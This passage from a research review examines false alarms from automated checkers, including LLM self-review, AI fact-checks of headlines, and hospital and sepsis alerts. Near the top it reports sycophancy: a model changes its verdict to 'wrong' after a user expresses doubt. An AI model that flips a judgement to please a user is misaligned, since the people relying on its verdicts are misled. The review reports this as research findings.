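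The wording of the request also mattered. GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.0 on the common-sense test before any review. After one review, it scored 81.5 when the instructions said the answer could be correct or incorrect, but 74.5 when they asked the model to decide whether the answer was correct and, if not, to find the problems.

These models are now old, but newer work describes similar behaviour. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example in which a model's final verdict on an item changed from "acceptable" to "wrong" when the researchers added a line from the user saying "I'm fairly confident this was wrong". A false flag gives a rewriting model much the same message, but this single example doesn't show how often models change their verdicts in response.

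Models can also abandon a correct answer that nobody has questioned. For *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), researchers read 80 cases in which a reasoning model got a competition mathematics problem right with a short reasoning limit and wrong with a longer one. In 54 of them, the model had explicitly abandoned the correct answer. In one case, it reached the correct answer, 220, then changed it to 198 after reasoning that it might have counted some possibilities twice.

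*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports that when Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, revised its answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems, it corrected 27 wrong answers but made 31 correct ones wrong. Its total number of correct answers fell from 1,220 to 1,216. The model fixed about 27% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 2.5% of its correct ones, but it had started with about twelve times as many correct answers as wrong ones. Many responses reached a limit on reasoning length before they were finished, so the model might do better with a higher limit.

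Review may also help less as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one did. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer shallow mistakes, so most of their remaining errors are harder to fix.

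## Laboratory experiments on people working with unreliable alarms

A person who has dismissed many false alarms may respond more slowly to later alarms or stop responding, unlike a rewriting program, which treats every flag the same way. Psychologists have studied this mostly with students who watch a gauge, a traffic display or a simulated road with help from an automatic alarm. None of these experiments tested a fact-checker, so their exact figures may not carry over. Their advantage is that an experimenter can add false alarms while keeping everything else the same.

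### Compliance and reliance

Compliance is acting on an alarm when it sounds, as when a reviewer looks up every claim the checker flags. Reliance is leaving something unchecked because no alarm has sounded, as when a reviewer skips the unflagged claims.

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use automated systems, developed this distinction in papers from 2001 and 2004. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) summarizes his argument that compliance should depend only on flag precision, and reliance only on the chance that an unflagged claim is right. For the checker that examined 10,000 claims, those figures were 36% and 99.7%, so a sensible reviewer would be wary of its flags but would trust the claims it left unflagged.

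If people behaved this way, false alarms would harm only compliance and missed errors would harm only reliance. Users might then respond slowly to flags from a checker that raises many false alarms, but it would still save them from reading everything else.

### Testing the prediction with a joystick and a gauge

Dixon and colleagues tested this with 32 students, who did two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball away from the edge of a box. They also watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key if its value left a permitted range, such as 5500 plus or minus 800. The value left the range in half of the 80 scored trials, each 30 seconds long.

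One group had no aid, and the others had one that spoke in a synthetic voice when it detected a failure. Each faulty aid was right on 48 of the 80 trials, and the researchers told participants which kind of mistake to expect. In the table, d′ measures how well participants distinguished failures from normal readings, using the aid if they had one.

| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Participants' d′ | Average response time |
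|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Participants whose aid raised false alarms did worse than those with no aid, while a miss-prone aid made no statistically significant difference.

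Participants agreed with 93% of the true alarms and only 35% of the false ones, so they must have been checking the gauge rather than simply ignoring the alarms. Checking slowed them down to 1.69 seconds per response to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for participants with the perfect aid. Much of the harm from false alarms was therefore time lost to double-checking, although participants also made a mistake whenever they agreed with one.

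The result for reliance contradicts the prediction. The aid that raised false alarms never missed a failure, so participants could safely have ignored the gauge until the voice spoke. Dixon and colleagues checked whether they did by measuring tracking errors in the joystick task during the seconds before any failure or alarm. Participants with this aid made larger errors than those with the perfect aid, even on trials in which the voice stayed silent, apparently because they were watching the gauge anyway. Misses did not affect compliance; participants with the miss-prone aid responded to its few alarms as quickly as those with the perfect aid.

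Average tracking error was 243 with the aid prone to false alarms and 182 with the one prone to misses, but the difference was not statistically significant. The claim that false alarms hurt overall performance more therefore depends on the results of the gauge task. The groups were also small, with eight people in each before the researchers excluded one from the miss-prone group.

The experiment may exaggerate the loss of reliance because the aid prone to false alarms gave an alarm on 72 of the 80 trials, so it was reasonable for participants to prepare by reading the gauge in advance. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation, but point out that decisions after an alarm were slower, not faster. A checker that flags 755 claims in 10,000 would give its users much less reason to prepare.

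### Aids that make both kinds of mistake

Each faulty aid in that experiment made only one kind of mistake, but Wiczorek and colleagues gave 60 students aids that made both kinds. The students saw a red cue indicating that the digit 3 was present or a green cue indicating that it was absent, then looked for it in a blurred grid of nine digits. They learned the right answer after every trial.

For two groups, green cues were right 90% of the time and red cues either 75% or 95% of the time. For the other two, red cues were right 90% of the time and green cues either 75% or 95%. The researchers measured compliance and reliance by how far each cue shifted a student's willingness to report a 3, compared with trials that had no cues.

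The accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on how students responded to red ones. But students used the green cues when 95% of red cues were right and stopped using them when only 75% were, although the green cues were still right 90% of the time. False alarms again reduced reliance, this time with an aid that gave a visible cue on every trial.

Dixon and colleagues had suggested that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and so lose trust in the whole system. That explanation fits this experiment less well, because the students saw both kinds of mistake equally clearly. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest instead that people fear misses more than false alarms, so any doubt about the system makes them check for themselves.

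A reviewer who stops relying on a text checker because of false alarms could spend a lot of time reading the claims it accepted. In the earlier example, reading all 9,245 accepted claims at three minutes each would take about 460 hours and find at most 30 errors.

### Slow responses and the cry-wolf effect

Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" when false alarms make people respond more weakly to later alarms. People may respond late, fail to respond, or both. Breznitz used the name in the title of a 1983 book, *Cry-Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*.

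*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched the aircraft's gauges for failures. An eye tracker measured how long they took to look at the gauges after an alarm. When an alarm sounded while they were inspecting a target, pilots with a perfect aid looked at the gauges after 4.5 seconds on average. Pilots with an aid prone to false alarms took 16 seconds, then spent roughly another seven seconds examining the gauges before they responded.

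During busy periods, pilots with an aid prone to false alarms reported only 42% of failures, compared with 58% for pilots with an aid prone to misses and 92% for those with no aid. The first aid raised only three false alarms in the whole experiment, although the researchers had warned the pilots to expect them. When the pilots were less busy, every group found every failure, so the cry-wolf effect seems to depend heavily on what else a person has to do.

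In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true. The rest responded to either all the alarms or none.

This habit, called probability matching, also occurs in simple guessing games. If a light is red 70% of the time and green otherwise, in random order, someone who always guesses red will be right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses red on 70% of turns will be right only 58% of the time. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports that people match even when money is at stake and there is no pattern to find. Many of them rated always guessing the more likely outcome as the better strategy after reading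 a description of it, so they may not have thought of it before.

### A strict checker against a lenient one

Probability matching can reverse the choice between two checkers. The checker in the earlier example detects 90% of errors and flags 5% of correct claims. Compare it with a stricter one that detects only 60% of errors but flags just 0.5% of correct claims. Both examine 10,000 claims, of which 300 are wrong. Suppose that reviewers choose which flags to investigate at random, that the share they investigate equals flag precision, and that they recognize every error they investigate. Then

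errors caught = correct flags × flag precision

| | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Correct flags | 270 | 180 |
| False alarms | 485 | about 49 |
| Flag precision | 36% | 79% |
| Errors caught if reviewers investigate every flag | 270 | 180 |
| Errors caught if reviewers match precision | 97 | 142 |

With matching, reviewers do more work with the lenient checker and catch fewer errors. They investigate about 270 of its flags to catch 97 errors, compared with about 180 of the strict checker's flags to catch 142.

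Matching also changes the best threshold for a single checker. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, the original checker would lead to the most corrections, about 150, if it flagged roughly two-thirds of errors instead of 90%. The cost rule, which assumes reviewers investigate every flag, favoured the 90% setting.

Bliss and colleagues' result directly supports the matching assumption. The eye-tracking experiment supports it less directly, since busy pilots with an aid prone to false alarms missed most failures. But in neither experiment was checking alarms the participants' main job.

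Dixon and colleagues' experiment counts against matching. About 56% of the alarms from their false-alarm-prone aid were true, so matching predicts that participants would have followed about 56% of both true and false alarms. Instead they followed 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones. If reviewers responded to the lenient checker's flags at those rates, they would catch about 251 errors, far more than the strict checker could flag. They would also wrongly change about 170 accurate claims, a harm that the matching calculation leaves out.

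*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) provides stronger evidence for lenient alarms. Student pilots steered with a joystick while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. In the first experiment, an alert system made equal numbers of false alarms and misses. In the second, with different pilots, it made four times as many false alarms as misses, and about 70% of its alerts were true.

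The pilots with the more lenient system steered more accurately and were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, with a d′ of 3.38 instead of 1.89. The main sign of a cry-wolf effect was a delay of about a second in some conditions. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement, and each experiment had only 12 pilots. They also warned against applying the result to rare events, for which flag precision can be well below 50%, as it is for the lenient text checker (36%).

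These results may differ partly because some alarms are easier to verify than others. Dixon's participants could check the gauge in front of them in a second or two. A reviewer of text may need several minutes to find the right passage and interpret it, and so has more reason to skip a flag. That makes matching more plausible for text, but no experiment here tested it. Some reviewers may also skip the flags that look least serious. If their guesses are better than chance, they will catch more errors than the calculation predicts.

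### How reliable an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon reviewed earlier experiments to find out how unreliable an automated aid can be before it stops helping. Wickens and colleagues report that the review put this threshold at about 70% reliability. Below that level, people may keep using an aid even though they would do better without it.

The 70% figure is easy to misapply to fact-checking. Reliability in this research usually means the share of all the aid's judgements that are right, and in many of the experiments the failures it was meant to detect were common. In the gauge experiment, they occurred in half the trials. The lenient text checker is right about 95% of the time, and a program that never flags anything would be right 97% of the time when 3% of claims are wrong. Both are far above 70%, yet most of the lenient checker's flags are false and the program that never flags anything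 catches no errors.

Later experiments support the idea that better aids help more. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids that were 85% and 96% reliable improved people's ability to tell signals from noise. But people often gain less from a good aid than they could. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an aid with a d′ of 3, about as good as the lenient text checker, that also showed users its level of certainty. People using it did little better than the least efficient ways of combining two opinions would predict, and they combined information less efficiently than pairs of people did.

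The students in Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment would also have done better by copying the cues than by combining them with their own judgement. This doesn't mean that a reviewer should copy a fact-checker, because the digit appeared in half of the grids and at least 75% of the cues of either colour were right, compared with 36% of the lenient checker's flags.

### False alarms that people can understand

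Two systems with the same flag precision can affect trust differently. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested collision warnings on 64 drivers in a simulator. One group received accurate warnings and another received none. For the other two groups, only 5 of 17 warnings (29%) came before an event that required the driver to act.

One of the two inaccurate systems gave needless warnings at random, while the other gave them in situations that looked potentially dangerous, such as a vehicle parking, so the driver could see what had triggered them. The random warnings lowered trust and made drivers less likely to respond to later ones. The understandable warnings had the opposite effect.

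A text checker can make both kinds of mistake. If it flags "they landed on July 20" and shows a source that says "four days later", a reader can see that it failed to work out the date. If it flags the same sentence without a reason, the false alarm looks random. Showing the passage might therefore preserve some trust even if it doesn't prevent false alarms, though this is an inference from driving experiments.

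### Whether people can learn how good a checker is

All these responses depend on what people believe about the system, and people may have little chance to check those beliefs. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an AI adviser rather than a checker. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how much influence the model had gained or lost.

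The table shows how often students ended up choosing the model's answer to the fifth question after four conversations in which the model was always right or always wrong. "Feedback" means that students saw the correct answer after each question.

| Fifth question and form of advice | Record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, conversation | Always right | 95% | 90% |
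| Student unsure, conversation | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct, conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Student confident and correct, conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Student confident and correct, one-line hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| Student confident and correct, one-line hint | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Students who got feedback followed a model with a good record much more often than one with a bad record, but the record made no significant difference for students who got no feedback. The first two rows come from separate experiments, one with feedback and one without, while in the experiment behind the other rows, the researchers assigned students to feedback at random. The pattern was similar for one-line hints, which resemble a checker's verdict more closely than a conversation does.

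Students' trust in the model was high at first and fell when they saw it make mistakes. Learning its record did not always help them. In the last four rows, the model argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, so the 67% who followed a previously reliable model gave up a correct answer.

Students who received no feedback still learned something about how reliable their adviser was. In a survey afterwards, those with the unsuccessful adviser reported more errors than those with the successful one. But this did not affect whether they followed its advice on the final question.

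A reviewer who investigates flags gets only part of this feedback. Each investigation can reveal a false alarm, but reviewers usually don't recheck claims that the checker accepts, so missed errors stay hidden. The reviewer can therefore learn the checker's flag precision but not its detection rate. A reader who never looks anything up learns neither, and someone who has stopped investigating flags will not notice if the developer improves the checker.

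### Low trust and rejected advice

Distrust helps when it stops people from following bad advice, but it can also make them reject good advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had 20 doctors each diagnose 30 simulated patients. For each patient, the doctor chose a diagnosis, saw a recommendation from a simulated AI system and made a final choice. The doctor then saw the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

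When the doctor and the system initially disagreed, doctors with low trust in the system rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses in these cases, compared with 8% when it was lower. Some caution was reasonable, because the simulated system was right only 71% of the time and the doctors were right 74% of the time without it.

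These figures show only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary trust directly. A doctor who distrusted the system throughout contributed more low-trust cases than the others. Doctors who were confident in a diagnosis might also have trusted the system less and had better reasons to reject its advice. The study is consistent with the idea that false alarms lower trust and that low trust leads people to dismiss correct flags, but it tests only the link between trust and rejection.

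In another experiment, the system gave reasons for its recommendation only when a user's trust was low. Across the medical task and two versions of a science quiz, this reduced the rejection of correct advice at those moments by 13% to 31%. Giving reasons every time worked less well and made the doctors' final diagnoses less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who are constantly given explanations see many misleading ones and stop trusting the explanations too.

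## Experiments on readers shown mistaken fact-checks

Many readers who see "false" under a news headline will not look the story up, so they have little except the label to judge it by. The people in the gauge experiments, by contrast, could check an alarm themselves.

A false alarm can harm readers in two ways. They may believe the flag and reject a true statement, or they may stop trusting the checker and ignore a later flag that is right. The first usually happens when readers don't know the flag is false, and the second only after they discover some of the checker's mistakes or hear other people complain about them. Most experiments have measured only the first harm, which can be measured with one wrong label and one question.

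### ChatGPT's verdicts on 40 headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues recruited 2,159 Americans to judge 40 real political headlines, half of them true. The researchers had asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each headline was likely to be true and sorted its answers into "true", "false" and "unsure".

ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false (a 90% detection rate) and was unsure about the other two. It called four of the 20 true headlines false (a 20% false-alarm rate) and three true, and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, counts "unsure" as a wrong answer and puts the model's accuracy at 52%.

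About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Both halves had the same four groups, each with between 241 and 311 people:

- The control group saw no fact-checks.
- The "forced" group saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline.
- The "optional" group could click to see ChatGPT's answer.
- The last group saw fact-checks written by a person.

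The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. ChatGPT's answers did not improve it. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower in the forced group than in the control group and 0.3 points lower in the optional group, but neither difference was statistically significant. The human-written checks raised it by 18 points. ChatGPT's answers also made no significant difference to discernment in sharing, while the human-written checks raised it by 9 points.

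Responses varied by verdict, which the averages don't show. This table compares the forced group with the control group, in percentage points. A dash means the researchers reported no significant change.

| Headline and verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | – | +11.1 |
| True, unsure | 13 | – | – |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.8 | – |
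| False, called false | 18 | – | – |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |

When ChatGPT called a true headline false, about one reader in eight stopped believing it. An "unsure" verdict made readers more likely to believe false headlines. Averaged over 20 true and 20 false headlines, these two effects account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in discernment. However, these estimates rest on only six headlines, and the researchers had not planned to break the results down by verdict.

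The 18-point gain from human-written checks is better explained by their accuracy and definite verdicts than by a preference for human checkers. The researchers wrote these checks to be correct, opened each with a plain verdict and added a remark on the publisher's reputation. They didn't tell readers who had written the checks, and they ran this group about a year after the others. Most of the gain came from greater belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed as true.

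Letting people choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers did not solve the problem. About half the people in the optional group opened nearly every answer, and the rest opened only a few. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, those who opened its answer were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't. The answer probably didn't cause this, because readers chose which answers to open. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some had already made up their minds and wanted either to confirm their view or to catch the AI in a mistake.

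### A newer model with web search

ChatGPT 3.5 is now old, and it did worst on the true headlines, which were more recent than the false ones. In the closest newer test, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) used GPT-5.1 with web search and told it to consult professional fact-checkers where possible. It correctly identified 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones, depending on the study and the version of the chatbot.

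The researchers ran two studies with 705 Americans in total. Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, then rated each headline again after discussing it with the chatbot. One version of the chatbot used left-leaning news sources and the other right-leaning ones. Participants used both versions in the first study and chose one in the second. The political leaning of the sources made little difference to how much the chatbot changed participants' trust in the headlines.

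| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Readers responded to false flags about as strongly as to correct ones. He and colleagues measured the shifts in readers' ratings with Cliff's delta, whose absolute value is 0 when two sets of ratings are distributed alike and 1 when they don't overlap. The absolute values were 0.37 and 0.42 for true headlines called false, and 0.37 and 0.41 for false headlines called false. Readers received sources and could ask the chatbot questions, but this did not protect them from its mistakes.

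The design leaves some doubt about the size of these changes. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot in between, so some of the change may come from simply rating them again. GPT-5.1 also tended to give the same verdict each time it checked a headline, so its mistakes were probably concentrated in a few headlines that were harder to verify and easier to doubt.

The table suggests why the newer chatbot helped readers and the older one didn't. Confirming a true headline raised readers' trust about as much as rejecting one lowered it, so a chatbot should raise average trust in true headlines if it confirms more of them than it rejects. GPT-5.1 confirmed far more than it rejected, while ChatGPT 3.5 confirmed three and rejected four.

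A checker that only flags suspected errors doesn't give correct claims that boost. If readers responded to the 755 flags in the earlier example as they did in the first study, the 270 correct flags would remove about 210 points of trust from wrong claims, and the 485 false alarms would remove about 465 points from correct ones. Readers may respond differently to political headlines and ordinary claims, but the base rate matters to readers who believe every flag as well as to reviewers who have to investigate them.

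### Damage to statements that nobody flagged

A warning about a whole document can also make readers doubt the correct details in it, which psychologists call the tainted truth effect. In a 2017 experiment that He and colleagues cite as evidence, 434 Americans watched a four-minute video of speeches in Congress, read a news article about the speeches and answered questions about the video. Before the questions, some saw a warning that parts of the article were inaccurate.

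One group read an entirely accurate article, so the warning they saw was a false alarm. It lowered their memory scores by about 8 percentage points on one set of questions and 5 on another, though only the larger drop was statistically significant. It also raised the share of questions on which they chose "none of the answers are correct" from 7% to 15%. They still remembered more than people whose article left out the relevant details. The experiment measured memory, so it is only indirect evidence about belief.

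In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) compared general warnings with labels on particular headlines. Their 2,994 participants rated the accuracy of six false headlines and three true ones on a four-point scale, except for a control group that rated the claims without seeing headlines. Some participants first read a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on one from Facebook. Some saw "Disputed" or "Rated false" tags on four of the false headlines.

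| Intervention | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tags | −0.24 | No significant change |
| "Rated false" tags | −0.34 | No significant change |

The general warning lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 standard deviations and in true ones by 0.12. Among false headlines that carried a tag, "Disputed" lowered belief by 0.26 standard deviations and "Rated false" by 0.38. The share of people who thought a false headline was accurate fell from 29% without a tag to 19% with "Disputed" and 16% with "Rated false".

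Specific tags therefore lowered belief in false headlines without measurably lowering belief in true ones. They also seemed to keep the general warning from lowering belief in true headlines, since it had no such effect among people who also saw "Rated false" tags. This is probably because the tags showed readers which headlines to doubt. But Clayton and colleagues never put a tag on a true headline, so their result applies only to a checker that raises no false alarms.

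General warnings also seem to have little effect in research on AI advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention that focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements.

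Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, looked for spillover from fact-checks themselves. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two posts on a mock Facebook page, then asked them to rate two false statements and three true ones on a four-point scale. Depending on the group, the posts contained fact-checks, tips for judging news or news coverage of misinformation. Each type had two versions, and the fact-checks emphasized either the person who had made a false claim or the claim itself.

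In the United States, the fact-checks lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 and 0.37 points. The version that emphasized the person also lowered belief in true statements by 0.11 points, while the other version had no significant effect on them. In Poland, the fact-checks lowered belief in false statements by 0.21 and 0.29 points, but the version that emphasized the claim was the one that lowered belief in true statements, by 0.16 points. Since a different version lowered belief in true statements in each country, the emphasis may not be the cause. No intervention had a significant effect in Hong Kong.

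Hoes and colleagues argue that even a small loss of belief in true statements is serious, because people meet far more true statements than false ones. In the American results for the version that emphasized the person, the total loss of belief is larger for true statements than for false ones if fewer than about 23% of statements are false. This calculation weights all statements equally, although believing one dangerous false statement may do more harm than doubting several unimportant true ones. Both American fact-checks also improved discernment, but the news tips and the coverage of misinformation did not.

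*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, raises the possibility that some of this scepticism comes from tests that contain a large share of false items. In Clayton and colleagues' experiment, two-thirds of the headlines were false, so general suspicion was more reasonable there than it would be in most news feeds. Hoes and colleagues used more true statements than false ones, so the objection applies less to their results. The consensus statement also cites a meta-analysis in which "inoculation", or teaching people in advance how misinformation works, improved discernment overall.

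### Whether readers stop believing the checker

None of these experiments properly tested the second harm. That would require showing people a series of flags, letting them discover that some were false, and then measuring how they responded to correct ones. Discovering the errors is essential, because the students with an unreliable AI adviser relied on it less only when they saw the right answers.

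The results from DeVerna and colleagues may hint at lost trust, since ChatGPT's 18 correct flags did not significantly reduce belief in false headlines. Readers may have noticed its poor record on true headlines and discounted its verdicts. But they still believed its mistaken flags, so they were not ignoring it altogether.

Hoes and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted seven institutions, including fact-checkers, and found that most interventions had no effect on general trust or on trust in any of the seven. This result is reassuring about accurate fact-checks, but the participants had not seen the fact-checkers make mistakes.

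The most direct evidence comes from a task other than fact-checking. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

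People lost confidence in the tool, but by less than its record seemed to justify. If it kept failing at the same rate, a chance to use it would be worth about 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five in ten. The average bid fell by only 6 cents, compared with this 20-cent drop in value. The comparison is rough because success also depended on how well participants wrote their own instructions. Errors in diagrams are also easy to see, whereas a reader may never find out that a fact-check was wrong.

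The largest gap in this evidence is that nearly all of these results come from a single session. Hoes and colleagues questioned their American participants again a week later and found that all the effects had disappeared, including the lower belief in both false and true statements. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* likewise reports that warnings about fake news helped only briefly before partisan bias returned. The effect of a single false alarm may therefore fade quickly, but someone who uses a checker every day will see new false alarms before the effects of earlier ones have faded.

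## Records of alarm fatigue in hospitals, software and public warnings

Nurses, programmers and people in tornado-prone counties live with unreliable alarms for years, while most of the experiments on readers and volunteers lasted a single session. Records from hospitals, software and public warnings show how many alarms people face and how many are worth acting on. They contain less evidence of alarm fatigue itself, which is a slower or weaker response after many needless alarms, and the evidence on tornado warnings is contradictory.

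### Intensive-care monitors

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients set off more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but about 382,000 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

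Four nurse scientists then examined all 12,671 alarms for six types of heart rhythm disturbance and judged 88.8% of them false. Brushing teeth, for example, can produce a trace that looks like a dangerous rhythm. One patient accounted for 45% of these alarms, and most of that patient's electrode readings were weak, which can make a monitor miss heartbeats. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

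An alarm can also be correct and still useless. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers of the heart, and treatment guidelines don't call for drugs in hospital if it stops within 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues set aside 334 true alarms from one patient, whose implanted device ended each episode. The remaining alarms for this rhythm were

- 3,352 false alarms
- 156 true alarms for episodes that ended within 30 seconds
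- 12 true alarms for episodes that lasted longer.

About 5% of these alarms were true, and only one in 300 signalled an episode long enough to treat. All 12 of these episodes were life-threatening, so a nurse could not safely ignore the alarms.

False alarms and useless true ones have different remedies. A monitor that reads all its electrodes could recognize the toothbrushing. Better detection would not have helped another patient in the study, who had a persistent irregular heart rhythm and a heart rate of about 130 to 135 beats per minute. Nobody changed the hospital's default limit of 130 for this patient or silenced the alert for the irregular rhythm. The monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, mostly about a condition the staff already knew about.

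Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. They do describe a death, widely reported in 2010, in which a monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measures how intensive-care nurses responded to alarms. They responded ineffectively to 61% of alarms, meaning they ignored them, responded late, or silenced or disabled them without looking into the cause. After the nurses received a manual on handling alarms, the figure was 53%. Poor responses were common, but these figures do not show that earlier false alarms caused them.

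According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, responding to alarms takes up 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working time.

### Drug alerts and sepsis predictions

Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact badly. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a hospital where 92,272 orders produced 7,098 alerts. Doctors overrode 92% of the alerts. Earlier studies had found override rates between 58% and 95%, and recent ones found rates between 91% and 96%.

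An override rate is a poor measure of alarm fatigue, because a doctor may already know about a drug interaction and plan to monitor the patient. The alert is then correct but unnecessary, and the doctor is right to override it. But Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) point out in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* that too many alerts can lead doctors to override the important ones as well. Approval rates are similarly hard to interpret when people are prompted to approve an AI agent's actions. A high rate could come from careful people supervising a reliable agent or from people who have stopped reading the prompts.

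Predictions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are easier to score because researchers can check who developed it. Hundreds of US hospitals use a sepsis prediction program from Epic Systems, a medical records software company. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The program raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. These figures imply 843 correct alerts and 6,128 false ones, a flag precision of 12%.

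Of the 843 correct alerts, only 183 concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Doctors treated the patients in the other 660 cases promptly, so those alerts helped only if they prompted the treatment. If only the 183 count as useful, staff would have had to look into 38 alerts to find each useful one.

Epic had reported better results for its sepsis prediction tool. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributes the difference to different definitions of when sepsis begins and says that Epic relied on billing codes. As with automated fact-checking, the number of false alarms depends on what the evaluator accepts as the correct answer.

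Epic has since revised the program. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The table shows its performance with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | False-alarm rate | Flag precision |
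|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth had a third of Oregon's false-alarm rate but lower flag precision, because sepsis was much rarer there. The original program had a precision of 7% to 14% at the same detection rate, so the revision was an improvement. But the table counts each visit once, while the program updates its score every 15 minutes. If staff responded every time a score crossed the threshold, they would examine 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours.

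Both sepsis studies infer the risk of alarm fatigue from the number of alerts. Neither study measures whether doctors became slower to act on the alerts.

### Developers who dismiss bug reports

Bug finders, also called static analysis tools, examine a program's source code without running it and report likely mistakes. They resemble text checkers more closely than hospital monitors do, because a person has to read each report, look up the relevant passage and decide whether the report is right.

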